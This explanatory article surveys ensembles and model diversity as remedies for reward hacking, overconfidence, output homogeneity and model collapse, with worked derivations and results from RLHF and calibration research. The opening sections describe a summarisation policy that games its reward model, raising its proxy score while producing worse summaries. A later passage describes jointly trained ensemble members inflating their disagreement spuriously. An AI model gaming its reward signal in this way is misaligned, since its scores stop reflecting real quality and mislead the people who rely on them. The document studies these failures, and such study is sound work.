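# Model diversity and ensembling as defences against collapse in machine learning

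## What is collapse onto a single objective, and what is an ensemble?

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models whose outputs are combined by a fixed formula into one prediction or score. Engineers have long used ensembles to improve accuracy. More recently, researchers have tried them as a defence against a family of failures in which hard training narrows a system: it exploits faults in the measure used to score it, becomes overconfident in its answers, or repeats a few stock outputs. The defence works only if the models make different mistakes, and much of the evidence is about whether they do.

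*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple case of this problem at the AI company OpenAI. The researchers trained language models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. Having people grade every attempt would have cost too much, so they trained a second model to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer, and used its score as the training signal. Light training against that score produced summaries that people liked better. With heavier training, the score kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people thought were worse.

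The overtrained model wrote odd summaries that still carried the rough gist of each post. A post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics became "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by complaints and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a flatmate's rent took almost the same form, including the triple question marks and misspellings. The team produced this failure on purpose, using an earlier version of the scoring model, and people preferred summaries from its final models to the human-written reference summaries. The method can therefore work well up to a point, but that point can't be identified from the score alone.

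### How one score comes to steer the training

The objective in that project was a good summary. Nobody can compute that directly, so the team needed a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they wanted. Their proxy was a reward model: a language model with an added output that gives each summary a single number, r. It learned from pairs. Human labellers picked the better of two summaries of the same post, and training adjusted the scores until the formula

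P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

gave high probability to the choices the labellers had really made. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A lead of 0 means 50%, a lead of 1 about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%.

The policy is the model under training, here the summariser. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes three steps, which a team can repeat: collect human comparisons of outputs, fit the reward model to them, and train the policy to score higher. In the third step the policy writes a summary, receives its score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a charge for moving away from the starting model:

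R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y for post x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

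Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and needs no further training. The starting model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the resulting output distribution from the starting model's is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for n = 64 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning usually produces a much larger divergence.

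Distance matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model sees in use and those it learned from. The reward model learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and training the policy against it pushes the summaries out of that range. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by using one large reward model in place of the human and training smaller ones to imitate it. The "true" score first rose and then fell as the policy's proxy score increased. The KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early. It did not raise the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

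Their analysis includes a calculation that explains part of the problem. Suppose the proxy score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, and the expected gain in quality is only the fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the apparent gain. If the variances are equal, that fraction is half. But in this model, a higher score never lowers expected quality. Since the true score did fall, this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. The policy probably also reaches outputs about which the proxy is badly and consistently wrong.

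### Four forms of collapse

"Single-objective collapse", a non-standard term, here means that a system narrows onto whatever one training signal rewards. At least four failures fit this description, and each needs its own name because a fix for one may not help with another.

The summariser's failure is called reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors. Its outputs narrow to the region that the reward model scores too highly. An engineer notices this when the proxy score diverges from an independent judgement, made by people or by a differently trained model. It is called overoptimisation when true quality measurably falls as the proxy score rises.

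Overconfidence can arise without any reward model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a training procedure as underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on examples held out from training. Which model the engineer gets then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random starting values. The team found that these models behaved differently under stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. The set of explanations narrows because many fit the data, but the system acts on one as if it were the only one. Engineers can detect this by retraining with other seeds and comparing the models' answers on data that differs from the training data. They can also test calibration,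 the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

Output homogeneity occurs when a model, or a group of models, gives a narrow range of answers to a question that has many acceptable ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from each of 25 language models. They measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Average similarity within a single model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote about a river, with a smaller group of answers about a weaver.

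Researchers still disagree about how narrow that is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers. The concentration is therefore real, but the remaining answers were spread across a long tail of other images rather than forming a second cluster. They also found that answers to the same question can score as similar even when their ideas differ, with 20% to 32% of such pairs scoring above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original work scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same questions, so we don't know how much variety to expect.

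Model collapse is the degradation of models over successive generations, each trained on output from the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which the model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. Sampling alone is enough to start the process. If a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand and the training set contains 500 phrases drawn from the model, there is about a 61% chance that the phrase will be missing, and a successor trained only on that set cannot recover it. The first sign of collapse is growing error on rare cases while the average error still looks normal.

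In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. One group trained an image generator on its own pictures, saw the error double by the fifth round and then level off, and reported collapse. A second group looked at the same curve and concluded that the model had avoided collapse, because it defined collapse as error that keeps growing. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a remedy "prevents collapse" unless it specifies which kind.

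### Several estimates, several objectives, several models

People who recommend "diversity" as a remedy may have any of three arrangements in mind, and the summariser helps to keep them apart.

An ensemble would replace the single reward model with, say, five members, all trained to predict which summary a labeller would prefer. An aggregation rule then combines their five scores into one. Suppose the members give a bad summary −1.1, −1.0, −0.9, −0.8 and +2.0. The mean is −0.36, the median −0.9 and the minimum −1.1, so the summary scores badly under any of these rules, though the fifth model alone would have ranked it at the top. People can form an ensemble too. On one set of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeller agreed with the researchers 77.7% of the time, and the combined verdict of several labellers agreed with them 84.4% of the time.

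Training on multiple objectives is different from using an ensemble. The same team also had labellers rate summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence. Training a policy on all three ratings would give it three targets that can conflict, and someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a little more coverage. An ensemble doesn't require that decision, because its members all estimate the same quantity. Having three objectives also doesn't protect against a faulty estimate of any one of them.

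A model population is a set of models whose outputs are not combined. The models may train on one another's text, as models that learn from the public web increasingly do. A population might preserve variety across models, but it does not make any single answer more accurate, and it does not guarantee protection from model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other and concludes that only some collapse, depending on whether unstable sources feed them.

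An ensemble is therefore a natural remedy for reward hacking and overconfidence, where the problem is trusting one estimate. It is a less obvious remedy for output homogeneity. Five excellent reward models that agree on the best kind of summary would still pull the policy towards that kind, and a majority vote reduces varied answers to a single one.

### The assumption behind all of it

Ensembling assumes that different models make different mistakes, so that when one is wrong, the others are right. Using a population of models relies on a similar assumption, that models with different histories will lose different parts of the data. Using separate objectives assumes that an output that cheats on one should do badly on another. Whether these assumptions hold depends on where the errors come from.

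In underspecification, the data leave a question open and the random seed settles it. Models trained with other seeds may settle it differently, and their disagreement (the spread of their outputs on the same input) is a sign that the answer is uncertain. But some errors come from the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink did predict cancer in the training pictures, so using it helped a model fit them. A second classifier trained on the same pictures would probably share the fault. Averaging does not remove this shared error, the part that all members have in common. The number of members can therefore be misleading. A better measure is the effective number of members, which is how many fully independent models would reduce the error as much as the correlated ones do. An ensemble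 of five near-copies has an effective number close to one.

Reward models show both kinds of error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives two real examples of bad replies from a chat assistant. One was off-topic; a single reward model scored it well, and the ensemble corrected the mistake. The other was long-winded and did not answer the question, but all five models in the ensemble scored it well, so they agreed just as they would have on a good reply.

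## Why does combining models reduce error, and when does it stop helping?

Averaging several models' predictions helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For models that predict a number, *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) shows that the squared error of the average prediction exactly equals the models' average squared error minus their disagreement. This equation is called the ambiguity decomposition because Krogh and Vedelsby called the disagreement "ambiguity".

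### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose J members predict f₁, f₂, …, f_J for an input whose true value is y, and let f̄ be the mean of their predictions. Each member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fⱼ − y)² = (fⱼ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(fⱼ − f̄)(f̄ − y)

Now average this over all the members. The last term vanishes, because the distances above the mean exactly offset the distances below it. Rearranging the rest gives

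(f̄ − y)² = average of (fⱼ − y)² − average of (fⱼ − f̄)²

For example, suppose three reward models give scores of 8, 11 and 14 to a summary whose true quality is 10. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The mean score is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The scores' squared distances from the mean are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. Subtracting this from the average squared error gives the squared error of the mean score, 7 − 6 = 1.

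Disagreement can't be negative, so the mean's error is never larger than the members' average error, but the mean may be no better than the best member. In the example, the model that gave 11 was as accurate as the mean of all three, so averaging would not have helped an engineer who knew in advance to use that model. If the members are identical, they don't disagree, and combining them gains nothing, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out.

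Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite this equation as the reason all ensembles work, though it holds only for squared error and a plain average. With other aggregation rules, an ensemble can have a larger error than its members have on average. In the example, taking the highest of the three scores gives 14, with a squared error of 16, more than twice the members' average. Taking the lowest gives 8, with a squared error of only 4, but that is because the true quality was nearer the low end of the scores. If the true quality had been 12, the lowest score would also have had a squared error of 16.

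### Why more disagreement is not always better

The equation seems to recommend making the members disagree as much as possible. But disagreement and average error usually rise together, since moving a prediction away from the others tends to move it away from the truth too. To separate the two, Wood and colleagues look at what happens on average over all the training sets that the members might have had. Apart from noise in the data, which no model can remove, they get

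expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias is the error in a model's average prediction across training sets. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Diversity is the expected disagreement among the combined models' predictions.

Wood and colleagues tested this on decision trees that predict house prices in California, each trained on a different random resample of the data. As they added trees, average bias and average variance stayed the same, and the whole improvement came from diversity. They also compared neural networks of different sizes on images of handwritten digits. Ensembles of small networks were clearly more diverse than ensembles of networks five times as wide, but the wider networks made the better ensemble because their lower bias and variance outweighed the lost diversity. Disagreement therefore helps at a given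 level of member quality, but an engineer can easily sacrifice too much quality to get it. Disagreement can also be spurious. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues found in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that members trained together to minimise the ensemble's error inflate their disagreement in ways that don't carry over to new data.

Networks with the same architecture, trained in the same way on different random samples, all have the same bias. By the same analysis, averaging them reduces the variance part of their squared error but leaves the bias unchanged. Models of different types may have biases in opposite directions, which at least partly cancel when the models are averaged. If one type of model is typically 2 too high and another is typically 2 too low, their average squared bias is 4, but the mean of their predictions has no bias. If both are typically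 2 too high, so is the mean.

### From numbers to classes and votes

A classifier usually gives a probability for each class, and the standard measure of its error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right class. Wood and colleagues show that the decomposition holds exactly for cross-entropy if the ensemble averages the logarithms of its members' probabilities and then rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one. The disagreement term is then the average KL divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and each member's.

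They illustrate the rule with two models that assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 to one of two classes. The combined probability is about 0.90, and the ensemble's cross-entropy is 0.085 below the members' average, whichever class is right. Most engineers take the plain average of the probabilities, here 0.835. That rule can't do worse than the members' average either, but the size of the gain depends on which class is right, so engineers can't calculate it from the predictions alone. The gain is 0.013 if the favoured class is right and 0.55 if it is wrong.

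A majority vote isn't guaranteed to do as well as a member picked at random. Suppose three classifiers label a picture "cat", "dog" and "dog", so the vote is "dog". If the picture shows a dog, the vote does better than a random member, which would be wrong a third of the time, but if it shows a cat, the vote does worse, because a random member would be right a third of the time. The members disagree by the same amount in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that when the score counts only right and wrong answers, the ensemble's gain always depends on the correct label, whatever the aggregation rule.

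When models vote, diversity can matter more than individual accuracy. One comparison on handwritten digits tested a random forest against another kind of tree ensemble. A random forest makes its trees differ by letting each split consider only some of the features. It did worse at first because its trees varied more, which hurt small ensembles, but it overtook the other method as the number of trees grew.

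Whether a vote helps over many questions depends on how often the voters are right. The classic result is from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. It applies when there are two possible answers, the voters' successes are independent, and each voter has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with each added pair of voters and approaches 1.

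If five voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. That is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right, which are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. With 25 voters the figure is about 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%. By the same theorem, majority voting reduces accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. The majority of five voters who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 32% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

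The weak premise is that voters err independently. Not communicating doesn't make voters independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. They still share evidence, concepts and working conditions, so one voter's error makes the others' errors more likely. Separately trained models don't communicate either, but they often learn from the same data.

Suppose four fifths of the questions are ordinary ones, on which each voter is right 70% of the time, and the rest have misleading evidence, on which each is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote among very many voters gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80% instead of approaching 100%. A majority of five still reaches about 68%, almost exactly as before, so a trial with only a handful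 of voters would not reveal this limit.

### What correlation costs

For members that output scores, a short derivation shows exactly how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of combining them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies it to panels of reward models and of language models that act as judges. Suppose J members are equally good, meaning that their errors average zero and have the same variance, σ². (This σ is unrelated to the function σ in the reward model's formula.) Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of each pair of members. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together.

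The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances and all the covariances between pairs. Here there are J variances of σ² each, and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by J, and therefore divides its variance by J²:

Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

As J grows, the 1/J term approaches zero and the other term approaches ρ. So a variance of ρσ² remains however many members the engineer adds.

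The effective number of members follows directly. The mean of n independent members has a variance of σ²/n, and setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If ρ is the correlation between members' errors, five members are equivalent to 5 independent ones when ρ is 0, 2.5 when ρ is 0.25, and about 1.2 when ρ is 0.8. This effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many members are added.

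| Average correlation ρ | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

An ensemble of five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 has 84% of a single model's error variance, and an ensemble of a hundred still has 80%. Two models with uncorrelated errors do better than any number of equally good models whose errors have a correlation above 0.5. The same effect occurs in surveys, where ten interviews in one household give a pollster less information than ten interviews in different households. Afrin and Shihab note that survey statisticians have an equivalent formula, which they credit to Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965).

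These figures are probably optimistic for real ensembles, because the derivation assumes that errors average zero. If every member is also 3 too high on average, the expected squared error increases by 9 for any J. The correlation may also be high in practice. Afrin and Shihab estimated that the effective number of models in one four-model panel was about 1.5, although they measured errors against another model's scores rather than the truth.

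### Shared error and the limits of disagreement

It helps to write each member's error as the shared part c plus a part uⱼ that belongs to member j alone:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

If these parts are independent and average zero, then

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding members shrinks only the member-specific part. The correlation ρ is the shared part's fraction of a single member's variance, which is why ρσ² remains however many members are added. Disagreement doesn't include c, because it measures distances from the ensemble's mean, and c moves the mean and every member by the same amount.

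A panel of models that disagrees less can therefore have the larger error. For example, two panels might each contain five reward models, every one with an error variance of 10. In the first panel, all the models have learned to overrate the same kinds of answer, so the shared part of the error has a variance of 9 and the member-specific part a variance of 1. The mean score has an error variance of 9.2, and the expected disagreement is 0.8. The models in the second panel share no error, so the full variance of 10 is member-specific. Their mean score has an error variance of only 2, but the expected disagreement is 8. An engineer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the first panel, whose mean score has more than four times the error variance.

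The ambiguity decomposition implies that the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement, because the ensemble's squared error can't be negative. If three scores have a disagreement of 6, for example, their average squared error must be at least 6, whatever the true value is. But low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error. Krogh and Vedelsby noted in 1994 that a strongly biased ensemble will show little disagreement because its networks have learned very similar functions.

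Disagreement is therefore most useful when most of the error is specific to each model rather than shared. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to learn a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and added the one on which the networks disagreed most to the training set. The resulting ensemble was significantly more accurate than one trained on random examples. The same idea has worked less well for reward models. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing training examples by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error. A large shared error would produce that result, though there are other possible explanations.

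Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, neither disagreement nor any other statistic computed from the members' scores can detect shared error. If the three models that scored a summary of quality 10 at 8, 11 and 14 had each scored it 5 points higher, their scores would be 13, 16 and 19. The disagreement would still be 6, but the ensemble's squared error would rise from 1 to 36. Someone who sees only the new scores can't tell whether the summary has quality 10 and all three models overrate it by an extra 5, or it has quality 15 and they judge it about as well as before.

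Each score is true quality plus error, q + eⱼ. Let h be any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Replacing q with q + h and every eⱼ with eⱼ − h changes the shared error by h but leaves every score the same. Anything calculated from the scores, including every measure of disagreement, therefore stays the same too.

Some shared errors are harmless. If every model overrates all answers to a question by 5, their ranking does not change, and best-of-n sampling still picks the same one. But if the models overrate only the long answers, it may pick a long answer over a better short one. Afrin and Shihab bound how much a search through many candidates can magnify such an error.

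To measure the shared part of the error, an engineer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or an exact test of whether an answer is correct. If this outside measure is imperfect, its errors enter the comparison with every member at once. When those errors have variance τ² and are unrelated to the members' errors, they add τ² to the apparent shared error and leave the disagreement between members unchanged, so they look just like a fault shared by all the members.

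Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. The engineer calculates the members' errors against each measure and takes the covariance between the two sets of results, which cancels the measures' noise. In simulations where the true variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625, this method came within 0.002 of it at every noise level they tried. Suitable real measures are harder to find. When they used two models from different families as the measures, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school-level maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the two must therefore have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, where no exact test exists.

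## Do ensembles make neural networks less overconfident?

Averaging the predictions of several neural networks gives a less confident prediction. This helps when the networks are overconfident, as they often are, but it can also make the combined prediction underconfident, and it does little when every network is confidently wrong about the same input. The standard method is the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simple way to estimate how far to trust a network's answer.

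### The deep ensemble recipe

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability for each class, and train it with a proper scoring rule. This is a measure of error whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy qualifies, so most classifiers already meet this condition.
2. Make several copies of the network, five by default, and give each one different random starting weights.
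3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. For each new input, average the copies' probabilities for each class.

The networks can also train on examples altered slightly in the direction that most increases the error. This helped on some datasets, but the benefit shrank as the number of networks grew.

Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made deep ensembles worse. A standard resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks generally do better with more data. The random starting weights and data orderings produced enough variety without resampling.

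On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network chose the wrong class 22.2% of the time. Five networks together were wrong 19.1% of the time, and ten 18.7%. Cross-entropy fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten, so the first five networks brought most of the gain.

A made-up example shows what averaging does to confidence. Three members classify two pictures, both of which show a dog.

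| | Picture 1: cat | dog | fox | Picture 2: cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Member 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Member 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The ensemble wrongly answers "cat" both times. On the first picture its confidence is only 0.57, low enough for a cautious system to pass the picture to a person. On the second, the members all make the same mistake, so averaging does not lower the confidence.

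An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members. On the first picture, the members' top probabilities average 0.69, and the ensemble's is 0.57. Averaging lowers confidence whenever the members favour different classes, even if their confidence was not too high to begin with.

### The 2019 comparison under distribution shift

The most influential early test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google, 2019), compared ensembles of ten networks with several rival methods on images, text and advertising data. It focused mainly on distribution shift, because a network that is well calibrated on familiar data may be poorly calibrated when the data change.

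For images, they used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. For advertising, they used 37 million records from Criteo of whether someone clicked on an advert, and created a shift by replacing some of the recorded categories with random ones.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. If 75% of the answers in a bin are right and their average confidence is 90%, that bin's gap is 0.15.

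Two of the alternatives to ensembles, temperature scaling and dropout, take little compute. Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. With τ = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The engineer picks the τ that works best on held-out data. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network many times and averages the predictions.

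The table gives the ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the ECE that the worst quarter of cases exceeded.

| Data | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
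| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

On images, the ensemble cut the median error by about 70% compared with a single network, and its lead over the methods that need less computation was largest in the hardest cases. On the advertising data, it did not improve calibration, but it did improve the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.366. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

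Ovadia and colleagues concluded that ensembles did best on most measures and that five networks might be enough. But every method's calibration got worse as the shift increased. The distortions were also artificial, and Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, cite earlier work that found little or no correlation between robustness to artificial shifts and to natural ones. In their own tests on pictures from driving datasets, classification accuracy fell below 80% in heavy rain, and the quality of the confidence estimates could also fall sharply.

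### Why random starts produce different networks

Changing only the starting weights and the order of the data might not produce useful variety. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) investigated this by comparing networks' predictions as well as their weights, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute nearly the same function.

One study compared independently trained networks with sets of networks derived from a single training run, which took less computation. These sets included snapshots from different points in the run and copies of the finished network with random changes to the weights. Networks within each set made similar predictions, even when their weights were fairly far apart. Independently trained networks had similar accuracy but disagreed on many more images.

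The difference was large on unfamiliar inputs. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, then showed them photographs of digits. They measured disagreement as the KL divergence between the members' probabilities and the ensemble's average. Disagreement was 0.384 for independent runs and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the sets from a single run. Since averaging similar functions doesn't reduce overconfidence, the greater disagreement between independent runs probably explains much of the ensemble's advantage in the 2019 comparison. The team also tested the two sources of randomness separately and found that the starting weights mattered more than the order of the data.

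Independently trained networks still share some of their errors. Fort and colleagues derive how often two classifiers would disagree if their errors were independent. By their formula, two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on about 19% of images. The real networks disagreed less often than the formula predicts.

### Could one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks costs about five times as much to train and run as one of them. An engineer could spend the same money on a single larger network, so comparing an ensemble only with its own members may overstate its benefit. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) agree that an ensemble beats its members, but test whether the members' disagreement provides anything that a single network of similar accuracy lacks.

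They began with the belief that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which would give an extra warning. Their measure of uncertainty is

U = 1 − (the sum of the squared class probabilities)

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

U of the ensemble = average U of the members + disagreement

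For the first dog picture, the total is 0.54, made up of the members' average of 0.39 and a disagreement of 0.15. For the second, the members' average is 0.08 and the disagreement is close to zero.

The team trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each network was also less certain about those images. When the team compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same in both groups. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. So the higher disagreement added little warning beyond what the individual networks' probabilities already gave.

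Next they looked at which images an ensemble predicts better than a single network. For each image, they measured how much the Brier score improved when they replaced a standard network with an ensemble of four such networks, and how much it improved when they instead used one wider network of about the same overall quality as the ensemble. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Two ensembles of equal quality, or two single networks, would show about the same correlation.

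Their last test concerned robustness. Earlier researchers had plotted networks' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on familiar ones and found that the points fell near a straight line. A method is "effectively robust" if it does better under shift than the line predicts. Using 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, along with their own, Abe and colleagues found that ensembles fell on almost the same line as single networks. The result also held when they measured cross-entropy, the Brier score or calibration instead of accuracy, and when ensembles mixed different architectures of similar accuracy.

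This is compatible with a 2019 test by Ovadia and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in their single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy shift. They inferred that the ensemble's advantage was not just a matter of size. But the 2022 claim is about single networks that perform as well as the ensemble on familiar data, and widening a network doesn't guarantee that it will match the ensemble. Abe and colleagues say that training a matching single network is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network. The calibration results are also hard to compare directly. Abe and colleagues left ECE out of their robustness test because a network's ECE on familiar images barely predicted its ECE on shifted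 ones.

Later theory supports the challenge in a simplified setting. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied models that pass their inputs through fixed random functions and learn only how to weight the results. When each member has more weights than it needs to fit the training data, an infinitely large ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of weights. Ensembling smaller members does bring the classic improvement. The proof covers models that predict numbers, so it doesn't directly settle questions about a classifier's confidence. Cunningham and Pleiss also worked on the 2022 paper, so this isn't an independent check of it.

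In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) say that deep ensembles are still the gold standard, and conclude that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods whose members reach different solutions. They also place some single networks in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These networks use how far an input lies from the training data, and they need much less computation to run than ensembles. They may be the better choice for an engineer who mainly needs a warning about unfamiliar inputs.

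### When averaging makes confidence too low

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) showed that averaging networks' predictions can damage calibration, but it also reported the usual improvement for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The single networks were 70.8% accurate and somewhat overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.8%. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 78.4% and lowered the ECE to 5.9%.

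Then they corrected each network with temperature scaling before averaging. The individual networks' ECE fell to 2.1%, but the ensemble's rose to 13.2% because its confidence was now far too low. Some of this underconfidence was unavoidable. A well-calibrated network that is right about 71% of the time has an average confidence of about 71%, and the ensemble's average confidence can't be higher than its members', even though the ensemble was right 78% of the time.

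For two classes, they give a formula for the effect. Let p be the predicted probability of one class and y the outcome, 1 if the class is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their measure is

DC = average of (y − p)² − average of p(1 − p)

The first term is the actual squared error. The second is the squared error that would be expected if the probabilities were correct. DC, short for "deviation from calibration", is positive for overconfident predictions, negative for underconfident ones, and zero for calibrated ones. Averaging reduces the first term by the members' disagreement, as in the ambiguity decomposition, and increases the second by the same amount. Therefore

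DC of the ensemble = average DC of the members − 2 × disagreement

If the members are calibrated and disagree at all, the ensemble must be underconfident. More diversity increases this underconfidence, even though it reduces the squared error.

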